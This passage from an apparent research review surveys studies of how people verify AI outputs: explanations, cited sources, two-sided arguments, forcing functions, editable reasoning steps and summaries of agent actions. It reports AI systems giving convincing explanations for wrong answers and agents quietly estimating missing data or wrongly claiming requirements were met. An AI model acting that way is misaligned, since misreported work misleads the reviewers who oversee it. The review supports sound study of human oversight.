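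Because the four groups have equal weight, a usually accurate model can't earn a high score just because people accept everything. A judge who accepted every answer would score 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of correct answers, for an average of 0.5. Sorting by the first judgement also gives hard cases the same weight as easy ones. A good explanation has to change the judge's mind in the two groups the judge first got wrong, without causing new mistakes in the other two.

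Zhu and colleagues applied the measure to seven models and five sets of questions on mathematics and general knowledge. They used three language models as judges because thousands of human judgements would have been expensive. During the training of Tulu3.1-8B, accuracy on school mathematics rose by as much as 56 points, but the verifiability score changed little. Across the seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest verifiability scores, mainly because the judges missed more of their errors.

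Zhu and colleagues favour the interpretation that training makes explanations of wrong answers more convincing. Another possibility is that better models no longer make obvious mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to spot whatever the explanation looks like. Comparing the models can't fully separate these interpretations, because each model got different questions wrong. The only evidence about human reviewers comes from the small study with undergraduates, which found moderate agreement between people and the language-model judges.

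The team then rewrote explanations without changing the answers. Simpler language, numbered steps and a more professional style did not reliably help, and all three made scores worse on school mathematics. Rewording the explanations to sound unsure where the model had low confidence also made little difference, because the models' confidence often did not reflect whether their answers were right.

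Two methods that added new information worked better. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative attempts and rewrote the explanation to point out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For general knowledge, a stronger model checked each claim and marked any that seemed false or impossible to verify, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. These modest gains suggest that the information an explanation gives about the answer matters more than how clearly it is written. Quotes from a source similarly add information.

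### The case for explanations

The main advantage of explanations is speed. In the CSIRO study, people took about 8 seconds less per answer with an explanation than with passages. The difference was much larger in an older experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), partly because its passages were much longer. Crowdworkers used either ten Wikipedia paragraphs or a short explanation from GPT-3.5 to decide whether claims were true, and other people had written those claims to be hard to check.

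| | No help | Ten passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy when the explanation was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy when the explanation was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

People averaged 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations and 2.53 minutes with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people who saw it did worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed anything suspicious.

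GPT-3.5's explanations were right 78% of the time, so their benefits and harms nearly cancelled out. If right explanations helped as much and wrong ones hurt as much as they did here, explanations would give higher overall accuracy than passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. Current models are far more accurate than GPT-3.5, which strengthens the case for explanations in low-stakes work. That accuracy is less help to a reviewer whose job is to find the few remaining mistakes, because a wrong explanation could still be just as persuasive.

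Passages also depend on a search finding the right text. The ten paragraphs contained all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims. For the rest, people had to guess or use their own knowledge. A model that has read the whole document could explain how facts from several places fit together, which should help most with complex answers. Irons and colleagues cite interviews and evaluations in which people who check datasets were particularly satisfied with explanations when an answer needed more context.

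Satisfaction is weak evidence, though, because in the same team's experiment, explanations did the most harm on the longer answers. Shi and colleagues found that both kinds of AI help raised people's accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. On a set of factual questions, however, the three suggested answers lowered it by 26 points. The AI that suggested them could not search the web, so it may have supplied wrong facts that people could not easily check.

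Some outputs have no source passage to check against. A reviewer can compare a medical summary with the patient's note, but cannot look up the answer to a new physics problem. For outputs like the physics answer, the choice is between different kinds of explanation, or between an explanation and nothing.

Si and colleagues gave another group both the passages and an explanation that cited them. This group overrelied on the AI less than people who saw only the explanation, but was no more accurate than people who saw only the passages. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues with more favourable results, in which people often used evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

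### Explanations that argue both sides

Some researchers have tried to keep the benefits of explanations by presenting a case for the AI's answer and a case against it. The reader has to choose between them, and the case against may reveal a mistake that a one-sided explanation would hide. In the lisinopril example, the case against could quote "reduced from 20 mg to 10 mg", which would be enough to reject the summary.

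Si and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 to explain both why each claim was true and why it was false. People relied less on wrong explanations, but were not significantly more accurate than people who read the passages. One difficulty with the method is that the model has to argue for something false in one of the two explanations. For the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons and that only one spacecraft has visited it, GPT-3.5 argued that proposals for future missions showed that more than one had visited, and that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13. A careful reader can dismiss these arguments, but a stronger model might argue much more convincingly for a false conclusion.

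The Google DeepMind study included a similar display, with one AI fact-check arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. People did not over-rely on the AI, but they also didn't benefit from it when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided people. Jain and colleagues note that this display had twice as much text as any other, so people may have ignored it. The model also had no training in arguing for both sides.

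A newer experiment had better results. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) recruited people who had finished high school to judge AI answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants were meant to find the problems too hard to solve but still be able to follow an explanation. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

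| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Explanations for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided explanation made people accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. The two-sided explanation made them accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, though they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Each row represents only about 25 people and 100 wrong answers, so the 95% margin of error on a difference between two rows is about 14 points even if every judgement is independent. The reduction in accepted errors could therefore be due to chance.

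People's opinions were again a poor guide to what helped them. They rated the one-sided explanation helpful for 83% of answers and the two-sided version helpful for 72%. A company that chose its display by these ratings would have picked the one that led users to accept more mistakes.

Two-sided arguments also helped people judge claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two AIs, and debate worked better than advice from a single AI that argued for one side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also reports that debate led people to correct their judgements.

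It is easier for two-sided explanations to improve on one-sided advice than on plain evidence. Of these experiments, only those by Si and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues also tested source material on its own. Two-sided explanations did no better than the source material in the first and significantly worse in the second, though both experiments used models that are now old. In the Google DeepMind study, the arguments on each side quoted web pages word for word, but the quotes came with search results, reasoning and a verdict. A short case against the answer, built around one quote that contradicts it, might work better. A reviewer could check the quote as easily as a linked passage, and would also see why it might mean the answer is wrong.

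## Do reviewers look at the evidence they are given?

In many of the experiments described so far, the evidence was already on the screen, or the researchers discarded answers from people who had barely looked at it. AI products usually put evidence behind a link, and most people don't click. Listing sources can still reduce overreliance, though it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from people reading them.

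### Sources that most people did not open

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers also had a written explanation, three links to relevant web pages, or both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

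| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Clicked a source when the answer was wrong | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |
| Clicked a source when the answer was correct | – | – | 28.2% | 25.0% |

Adding sources to answers that had no explanation cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and slightly raised acceptance of correct ones. Adding an explanation as well removed most of the reduction for wrong answers. People often accepted wrong answers in every condition, partly because the team had chosen questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong.

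Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one for all four answers that had them. Participants rejected 37.0% of wrong answers when they opened a source, 24.2% when they had sources but didn't open any, and 19.5% when the answer had no sources. The researchers randomized which answers had sources, but participants chose whether to open them, so those who did may simply have been more careful people.

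People who left the links closed did slightly better than people who had no links, which is harder to explain. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may encourage slower, more careful thinking, but people who didn't click spent 1.08 minutes on an answer, hardly longer than the average of 1.02 minutes for answers without sources. Almost all the extra time spent on answers with sources came from people who clicked.

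Even people who opened a source still accepted 63% of wrong answers. The links led to whole web pages, so readers had to find the relevant fact themselves, which is the slow part of checking.

In a smaller study by the same team, 16 participants used ChatGPT on a video call while describing their thoughts aloud. They looked at sources much more often, clicking 63.8% of the time. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until they found the mistake through a source. People may check more when a researcher is listening than they would alone.

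### Evidence inside the task

When the evidence is in the same window as the answer, reviewers don't have to visit another website to see it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 crowdworkers to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each screen showed the claim, the verdict, the AI's certainty and two boxes that opened to show the documents the verdict was based on. One group saw no explanation, another saw an explanation of the verdict, and the third saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Both explanations quoted the documents.

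Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened a document. This fits the cost-benefit account, in which people check more when checking takes less effort. But explanations made people less thorough. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

Participants could open the evidence with one click, but they still chose to use 35.7% of the AI's wrong verdicts, along with 73.4% of its correct ones. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how many wrong verdicts people would have used without them. The result is also not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' result, because the alternative to using a verdict was to "do more research", which a person could choose without having noticed an error. Participants chose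 it for more than a quarter of the correct verdicts.

The groups with explanations opened fewer documents but did not use significantly more wrong verdicts. Perhaps the quotes in the explanations already gave them some of the evidence. So the number of documents a reviewer opens is a poor measure of how well they check.

Convenience may not be the only reason so many people looked at the evidence. Their task was to check facts, and they had up to five minutes per claim with nothing else to do. In early trials, some people focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, so the team changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the AI. A doctor with 20 notes to sign is more likely to ignore the source documents than the AI's output.

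People also had trouble judging the documents. The researchers had hidden the publishers' names, and some participants looked for other signs of reliability, especially statistics. They could therefore trust a document because it contained many numbers, even if those numbers were unreliable.

In ordinary use, people rarely open the sources an AI cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed browsing by 900 American adults throughout March 2025. When a search page included an AI summary, people clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits, counting only the first three sources in each summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Most of these people just wanted an answer and had no duty to check it, so the 1% figure is weak evidence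 about professional reviewers.

People don't necessarily look at references much more when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning references in the instructions. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but students hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12%. Most satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small to compare the systems reliably, but the rates were low for all nine.

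### Trust in unread citations

Even if people rarely open citations, the citations might still persuade them by looking like proof. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, tested this with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links to relevant search results, while others got random links taken from other people's questions.

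People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy even when the links were random, although they trusted answers with relevant links more. Five citations were no more convincing than one. Participants checked the citations, by hovering over them to see the web address, for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). When they checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 for trust on average, about the same as answers with no citations (7.73).

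People who checked also tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of existing distrust, though finding an irrelevant link could also lower trust. In the fact-checking experiment, participants who trusted the AI less also relied more on the documents. If distrust prompts people to check, they are least likely to check the errors they find most believable.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which a representative sample of 4,927 American adults saw AI search summaries on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. References increased trust in the summaries and willingness to share them, and invalid references did so as much as valid ones. Many of the invalid links may have looked plausible until someone opened them, whereas a random link in the other study could have an obviously unrelated address.

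Both experiments measured trust, not whether people accepted errors. Li and Aral changed only the references and kept the text of the summaries the same, so they did not test whether a link would make people believe a false summary. References also made people click more and spend longer on the page, so they encouraged some checking as well as trust.

The two effects can occur together. In Kim and colleagues' study, sources made people think a wrong answer was better justified (3.90 out of 7, compared with 2.81 without sources), but people also accepted fewer wrong answers. But the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might not help, or might even make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

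### Search results next to an answer

Putting the evidence directly on the page can avoid the problem of unopened links. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of nine AI answers from 1 to 5. Three answers were correct, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. A control group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw a picture of the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results.

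Both groups with search results rated hallucinations lower than the control group did, and did not differ significantly from each other. Fixed search results did not change ratings of correct answers, which suggests that they helped people recognise hallucinations instead of just making people suspicious of everything. People who ran their own searches also rated correct answers higher than the other two groups did, and felt more confident in their ratings.

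Searching may have helped with correct answers because people could change the query or open a page and read further, while the fixed results were only a picture. In a review task, this could reduce false rejections. But the study recorded ratings, not decisions to accept or reject, so it does not give a detection rate. Participants also had to search for every answer, which few people would do unprompted.

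Search results made people think less of the AI overall, whereas citations made people trust its answers more in the other experiments. The difference may be because two-thirds of the answers in this study were hallucinations. Reading the search results gave people many chances to discover a mistake, which they wouldn't get from seeing a citation without opening it.

The best layout may depend on how much evidence there is. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays on policy questions with help from an AI that cited web sources. The interface showed source details behind a button, in a pop-up card, in a list below the answer or in a sidebar next to the matching citations. Pop-up cards made it easy to check a source without leaving the text. But when answers had many citations, people with the sidebar wrote essays that an automated method scored higher for critical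 thinking and for combining sources. Everyone had to cite at least four sources, so the experiment does not show which layout would lead an uninterested reviewer to look at the evidence.

### How people question answers in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people respond to AI outside experiments, using two large collections of conversations with ChatGPT and other AI systems from 2023 to 2025. They looked at 368,644 exchanges in which the AI made a claim or recommendation that could be checked and the user replied to it. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these, for example by asking for a source, asking if the AI was sure or offering a correction. In the rest, they carried on as if the answer were right.

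A language model sorted the replies. One person reviewed samples of its labels and found about 90% correct, but nobody measured how many questions or objections the model missed. The records also leave out any checking people did elsewhere, such as clicking a link or searching the web.

Most of these users had little evidence to open. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address, while 31.9% appeared to mention research, experts or some other authority. Biswas and Lin estimate that such mentions were 10 to 20 times as common as links, even after allowing for detection errors. Some links may have been lost when people saved or shared the conversations.

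Conversations also varied widely around the 28.7% average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least 71% of the answers. These conversations were more often about technical problems or finding information than about writing. One reason may be that a technical suggestion can fail as soon as someone tries it, whereas users may not notice a mistake in a fluent paragraph.

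In *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic reports a similar pattern in 9,830 conversations with its Claude models from a week in January 2026. When Claude had produced a document, a program or another finished piece of work, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to note missing context. Polished work may discourage people from checking, but users may also have checked it outside the conversation, for example by testing the program or showing the document to a colleague.

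Asking an AI about its own answer is often a weak check. In the video-call study by Kim and colleagues, participants went back to each question and tried follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. They ended up with the same answer in 44 of 47 cases.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, saw a similar pattern when they planted false information in a chatbot's replies. Their 77 participants used the chatbot to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Some participants hesitated over the false information and asked the chatbot about it, but then believed its reply. People who accepted a lot of false information tended to copy whole sections at once, while those who accepted little read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted. A hospital could look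 for similar habits in how its staff handle AI drafts, but the study doesn't show that changing these habits would reduce overreliance.

### Making people look

Software can also interrupt a reviewer who is about to accept an answer without thinking. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and planned pauses stop people from acting on their first impression. In AI review, the best-known version hides the AI's answer until the reviewer has made their own judgement.

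According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions reduce uncritical acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations do, at least for one-off decisions. But the paper also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and none of the three forcing functions tested reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations. They were particularly ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

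Making a judgement first can make people less willing to accept advice, whether good or bad. In the mammogram experiment, for example, searching first reduced missed cancers overall, but not among the cancers the computer had marked correctly. Liu and colleagues also warn that forcing functions may lead to underreliance and add to mental workload.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. This reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Staff who feel that way might try to get around the step, for example by typing any answer just to see the AI's.

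The extra time depends on how much the reviewer has to do before seeing the answer. To make a full judgement first in data extraction, the reviewer has to read the article and extract the data again, which loses the time saved by having a second person only check the first person's work. For a summary, the reviewer would have to write one from scratch.

Asking for a smaller first judgement could keep some of the benefit. In the lisinopril example, the software could show the doctor the line from the note and ask whether the dose went up or down before revealing the summary. Xu and colleagues tried something similar when they divided hard questions into smaller ones and had people answer these without seeing the AI's answers. The AI's suggested answers helped people mainly where the AI was already right, but the help from the smaller questions did not follow that pattern, which suggests a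 lower risk of overreliance. However, someone has to choose the smaller questions, and a question about the dose would not reveal an error in another part of the summary.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests an even lighter measure, which is to add a click or a disclaimer at the moment of decision. Where the extra click goes probably matters. Requiring a click to open the evidence makes checking harder, while requiring one before the "accept" button gives the reviewer time to reconsider. Neither ensures that anyone reads the evidence, and a click that reviewers make hundreds of times a day could soon become automatic.

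Making people open every source could also take a lot of time. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, people took 2.11 minutes per answer when they clicked a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. Suppose that clicking caused all of the difference in accuracy between these cases, and that 5% of an AI's answers are wrong. Opening a source for each of 1,000 answers would then take about 17 extra hours, catch about 6 more errors and prevent about 66 false rejections. Links to the exact passage should take much less time to check than links to whole web pages. A hospital could require staff to open the evidence only for claims where a mistake would be dangerous, such as a change of dose.

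## Do visible reasoning steps help people find where a model went wrong?

Many AI outputs depend on a chain of calculations, searches or commands, and one mistake can make every later step wrong. Reviewers who can see the steps may be able to find that mistake and correct it without redoing the rest. In one experiment, students found more errors when software laid the steps out clearly. But people miss a large share of mistakes when they review the long records of AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking many actions on a computer.

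### What a step adds to an answer

In an invented example, a school buys 24 calculators at $8 each. The shop takes $1 off each one and charges $15 for delivery, and two departments split the bill equally. A model works out each department's share in four steps:

1. 24 calculators at $8 cost $192.
2. The $1 discount brings this down to $191.
3. Delivery brings it up to $206.
4. Half of $206 is $103.

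The correct answer is $91.50, but $103 looks plausible for such a bill. A reviewer who sees only the $103 has to solve the whole problem to discover that it is wrong, and still won't know where the model made the mistake. With the steps, the reviewer can see that step 2 takes off $1 once instead of 24 times. Step 1 is correct, and steps 3 and 4 are correct calculations with a wrong input. The reviewer can correct step 2 to $168 and redo only the last two steps, which give $183 and then $91.50.

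This works only if the reviewer compares the steps with the question. The arithmetic in all four steps is right, and it could be right even if the model had ignored the discount altogether, so someone who checked only the sums would approve the solution. The written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but a reviewer can still use them to find a mistake in the argument.

Zhu and colleagues found that undergraduates judged mathematics answers about equally well with and without the model's working. But the students' task was to judge the answer, and steps may mainly help people find and fix mistakes.

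### Four ways to show the same steps

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the layout of the steps affects how well people check them. The study used word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics questions, with solutions of four to seven steps. The wrong solutions came from an existing dataset with nine kinds of planted error, including wrong calculations, missing steps and unit conversion mistakes.

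The analysis covered 125 students at two American universities. Each student checked ten solutions in one of four formats:

- plain text, with the steps in ordinary paragraphs
- highlighted steps, which appeared one at a time with important numbers in colour
- pseudo-code, in which each line defined or updated a named value, as in a simple computer program
- a graph, with boxes for the quantities and lines between them for the calculations

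The last three formats also showed the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, and had buttons for moving through the steps. Students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step named | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
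| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People did significantly better at both tasks with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three, and no format was significantly faster than another.

The results for naming the faulty step are more convincing, because a student can't find the right step just by being suspicious of everything. With four to seven steps, a random guess would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. The graph may have helped because it shows which numbers go into each calculation. In the calculator example, it would show the $1 discount going into the subtraction without being multiplied by 24.

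The experiment can't show which feature made the difference, because the interactive formats changed several things at once. Every group saw the reasoning steps, so the experiment tested which way of presenting them works best, not whether people need to see them.

### When nine solutions in ten are wrong

Of the 500 solutions in the pool, 450 were wrong. Each student saw nine wrong solutions, one for each kind of error, and a single correct one. A student who rejected everything would therefore have scored 90%, higher than the average for any of the four groups. The accuracy figures include judgements of the correct solution, although the paper's abstract calls them an "error detection rate".

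The detection rate *d* can still be narrowed down. With one correct solution in ten,

accuracy = 0.1·*a* + 0.9·*d*

where *a* is the share of correct solutions that students accepted. Since *a* must lie between 0 and 1, *d* was between 71% and 82% for plain text and between 84% and 95% for the graph. These ranges don't overlap, so students with the graph caught more errors however they judged the correct solutions. The ranges for highlighted steps (78% to 90%) and pseudo-code (81% to 92%) do overlap with the range for plain text. For those formats, the better evidence is that students more often named the faulty step.

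The study provides almost no evidence about false rejections. Each student reviewed only one correct solution, so each format had only about 31 chances to produce a false rejection. The margin of error on a difference between two formats would be roughly 20 percentage points.

This matters when most solutions are correct. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 solutions right. Given the ranges above, reviewers with the graph would catch between 1 and 12 more of the 50 errors than reviewers with plain text. But if the graph also raised the false rejection rate by two percentage points, they would reject 19 more correct solutions.

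Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted every student to see all nine kinds of error, and thought that adding nine correct solutions would tire the students. They could have kept to ten solutions by giving each student five correct and five wrong ones, and varying the kinds of error between students.

The mix may also have made students unusually alert, since they encountered an error almost every time. This may partly explain why coloured steps seemed to help in this study. In the HoT study, where half of the answers were wrong, highlighted chains of thought made students miss more errors. Having to name the faulty step may also have made students in this study read more carefully.

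The paper also gives exactly the same test result (*H* = 13.12, *p* = 0.004) for accuracy, for naming the faulty step and for time. Three different measures are very unlikely to produce the same value, so at least two of these results are probably misprints. The separate comparisons between formats have their own values, and those with plain text support the main findings.

### Correcting one step and rerunning the rest

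In an ordinary chat, a user who finds a mistake has to describe it and wait for a new answer, which may repeat the mistake or introduce another. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user edit the faulty part of the reasoning directly, and the model then continues from the corrected version. On science and mathematics problems, this improved the success rate of corrections by more than 25% and used about 40% less text than other methods. These figures measure how well a model uses a correction after someone has found the mistake.

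Other systems break the reasoning into parts that are easier to edit. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), each step includes its goal, its assumptions and an intermediate result. When a user corrects a step, the system keeps everything before it and regenerates what follows. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes Hippo, which displays the reasoning as a tree that users can add to, edit or prune. An early version made users confirm the reasoning at every point in the tree, which took too much of their attention.

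An older experiment measured whether such editing improves results. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) presents STEPS, a tool that turns a question into a database query and explains the query step by step in plain English. A user who spots a wrong step rewrites it in ordinary words, and the tool regenerates only that part of the query.

Twenty-four people used STEPS and two rival tools, with ten minutes and eight questions per tool. With STEPS, 86% of the queries they completed were correct, compared with 68% with a tool that offered corrections in drop-down menus and 57% with one that asked yes-or-no questions. People who had never used the query language did about as well as experts.

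The researchers also simulated a perfect user who always knew which step was wrong and how to describe the right one. With this help, STEPS produced the correct query 97.9% of the time. The simulation and the human study used different measures, but the gap suggests that real people still found it difficult to spot and describe the error. The models behind all three tools are long out of date.

Editable steps had a less certain effect on data analysis. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared three tools based on GPT-4 Turbo. The first was an ordinary chat. The second showed the analysis one step at a time, with assumptions and code that users could edit. The third divided the work into editable assumptions, a plan and code.

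All 18 participants were experienced in data analysis and knew they had to find and fix the AI's mistakes. The researchers chose tasks that the AI failed every time without help, and each task had two problems to fix. In a question about the best-rated Nivea products, for example, the AI overlooked products sold under Nivea's sub-brands.

| Tool | Tasks attempted | Declared finished with a problem remaining |
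|---|---|---|
| Chat | 36 | 13 |
| Editable phases | 36 | 10 |
| Editable steps | 36 | 8 |

The differences were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in completion time. But participants felt more in control with the two editable tools and found it easier to step in and fix mistakes. One said that the fixed assumptions in the chat version led them to "just go with it as opposed to being critical".

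Rerunning later steps can also discourage corrections. If participants edited a later step and then changed an earlier one, the tool discarded their edit to the later step, so some avoided going back. A better tool would keep any later correction that still applied, though it would need a way to tell which ones did.

Starting over with a new prompt has the same drawback on a larger scale. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people using an ordinary spreadsheet agent hesitated to ask for corrections because the agent might redo everything and break the spreadsheet. The PISTA system paused at each step and let them change only that step. They made single, targeted edits instead of writing full prompts, and their instructions were significantly shorter.

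### Mistakes in the search behind an answer

A model can reason correctly and still give a bad answer because an earlier search found the wrong evidence. The system in *VArify* lets food scientists trace an answer back through the search and fix the error there. It uses FoodAtlas, a database that links foods to the chemicals they contain and chemicals to diseases, using facts extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers.

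VArify splits a question into smaller ones. For those it sends to the FoodAtlas database, it matches each food, chemical or disease to the entry with the most similar name. It then retrieves the related facts and writes an answer. Users can see the smaller questions, the matches and the facts, and open the sentence from the paper behind a fact. They can also choose a different match, delete an irrelevant question or remove a fact, then rerun the search and answer with those changes.

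In the paper's main example, a researcher asks which foods are good for patients with heart disease and gets no results. The system has matched "heart disease" to "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition with fewer facts in the database. This error is visible in the list of matches but not in the final answer. Choosing the broader entry and rerunning the search brings up foods linked to chemicals that may be beneficial.

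One of six food scientists who tried VArify found and fixed this mistake. The scientist also questioned a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, a chemical found in turmeric. The supporting sentence described an experiment in which researchers injected curcumin into blueberries. The search had worked properly in this case, but the database was wrong.

The system also shows a summary of the evidence before its answer, and users must tick a box to confirm they have reviewed it. The team added this after testing a simpler version with planted errors. In that test, five students tended to read the answer first and then look for facts that matched it. In the later test, one scientist found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box.

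These tests show that people can trace and repair errors in this way, but not how often they would. The second test had no planted errors and no comparison group, and the paper states that its results don't establish that verification improved. A user could also make an incorrect change and get a worse answer. If the search results lack a relevant fact that the user doesn't know, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

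### Reviewing what an AI agent did

An agent's record can list every page it opened, button it clicked and command it ran, often with the agent's own commentary. Most of this doesn't help a reviewer check the result. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 records from web-browsing agents. The agents took 12.26 steps on average, but a person needed only 3.09 of them to trace or check the answer. The rest were mostly failed attempts, abandoned searches and website navigation.

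*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review records of an agent's actions, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave tasks to Magentic-UI, an agent that lists its actions alongside summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong figure. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the records long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

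The second study replaced the long record with three kinds of summary, though participants could still open the full record. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A written explanation of the result included links to screenshots. A checklist showed which requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed, for example that the family did not live in the state.

| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Correct results judged correctly | Average time on wrong results |
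|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

When participants accepted a wrong result, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this because it shows a sensible plan but not how the agent carried it out. An agent can search the right website in the right order and still misread a price. The ranking of the summaries is uncertain, though, because each came with different tasks and each figure for wrong results is based on only 23 judgements.

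For the third study, the team added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. The agent now used GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. Twelve new participants judged half of the results with this display and half with the original. Overall, they were correct 77.1% of the time with the new display and 72.9% with the original, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

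The detection rate did not improve. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each display, and that the small gain came from two fewer false rejections. They caught errors faster with the new display, in 3.8 minutes instead of 4.5, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong result (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The checklist may have contributed, because it followed the agent's own account and showed a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

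Zhang, Hwang and Nam's system, HANSEL, shows reviewers the web pages behind an AI agent's answer instead of a description of them. A language model picks out the relevant pages, and the software reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place. In one case, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had searched in Highland Park, a different city. A reviewer can see the wrong location, change it on the page and get the right results without setting the other filters again.

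Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary display with source links for another four. Both displays included the agent's list of steps. For each task, participants had to accept the agent's answer or supply a better one, so the study measured whether they could correct errors as well as detect them.

| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 60.7% | 67.9% |
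| Correct answers kept | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Average time for tasks completed correctly | 167.7 seconds | 130.4 seconds |
| Average confidence out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

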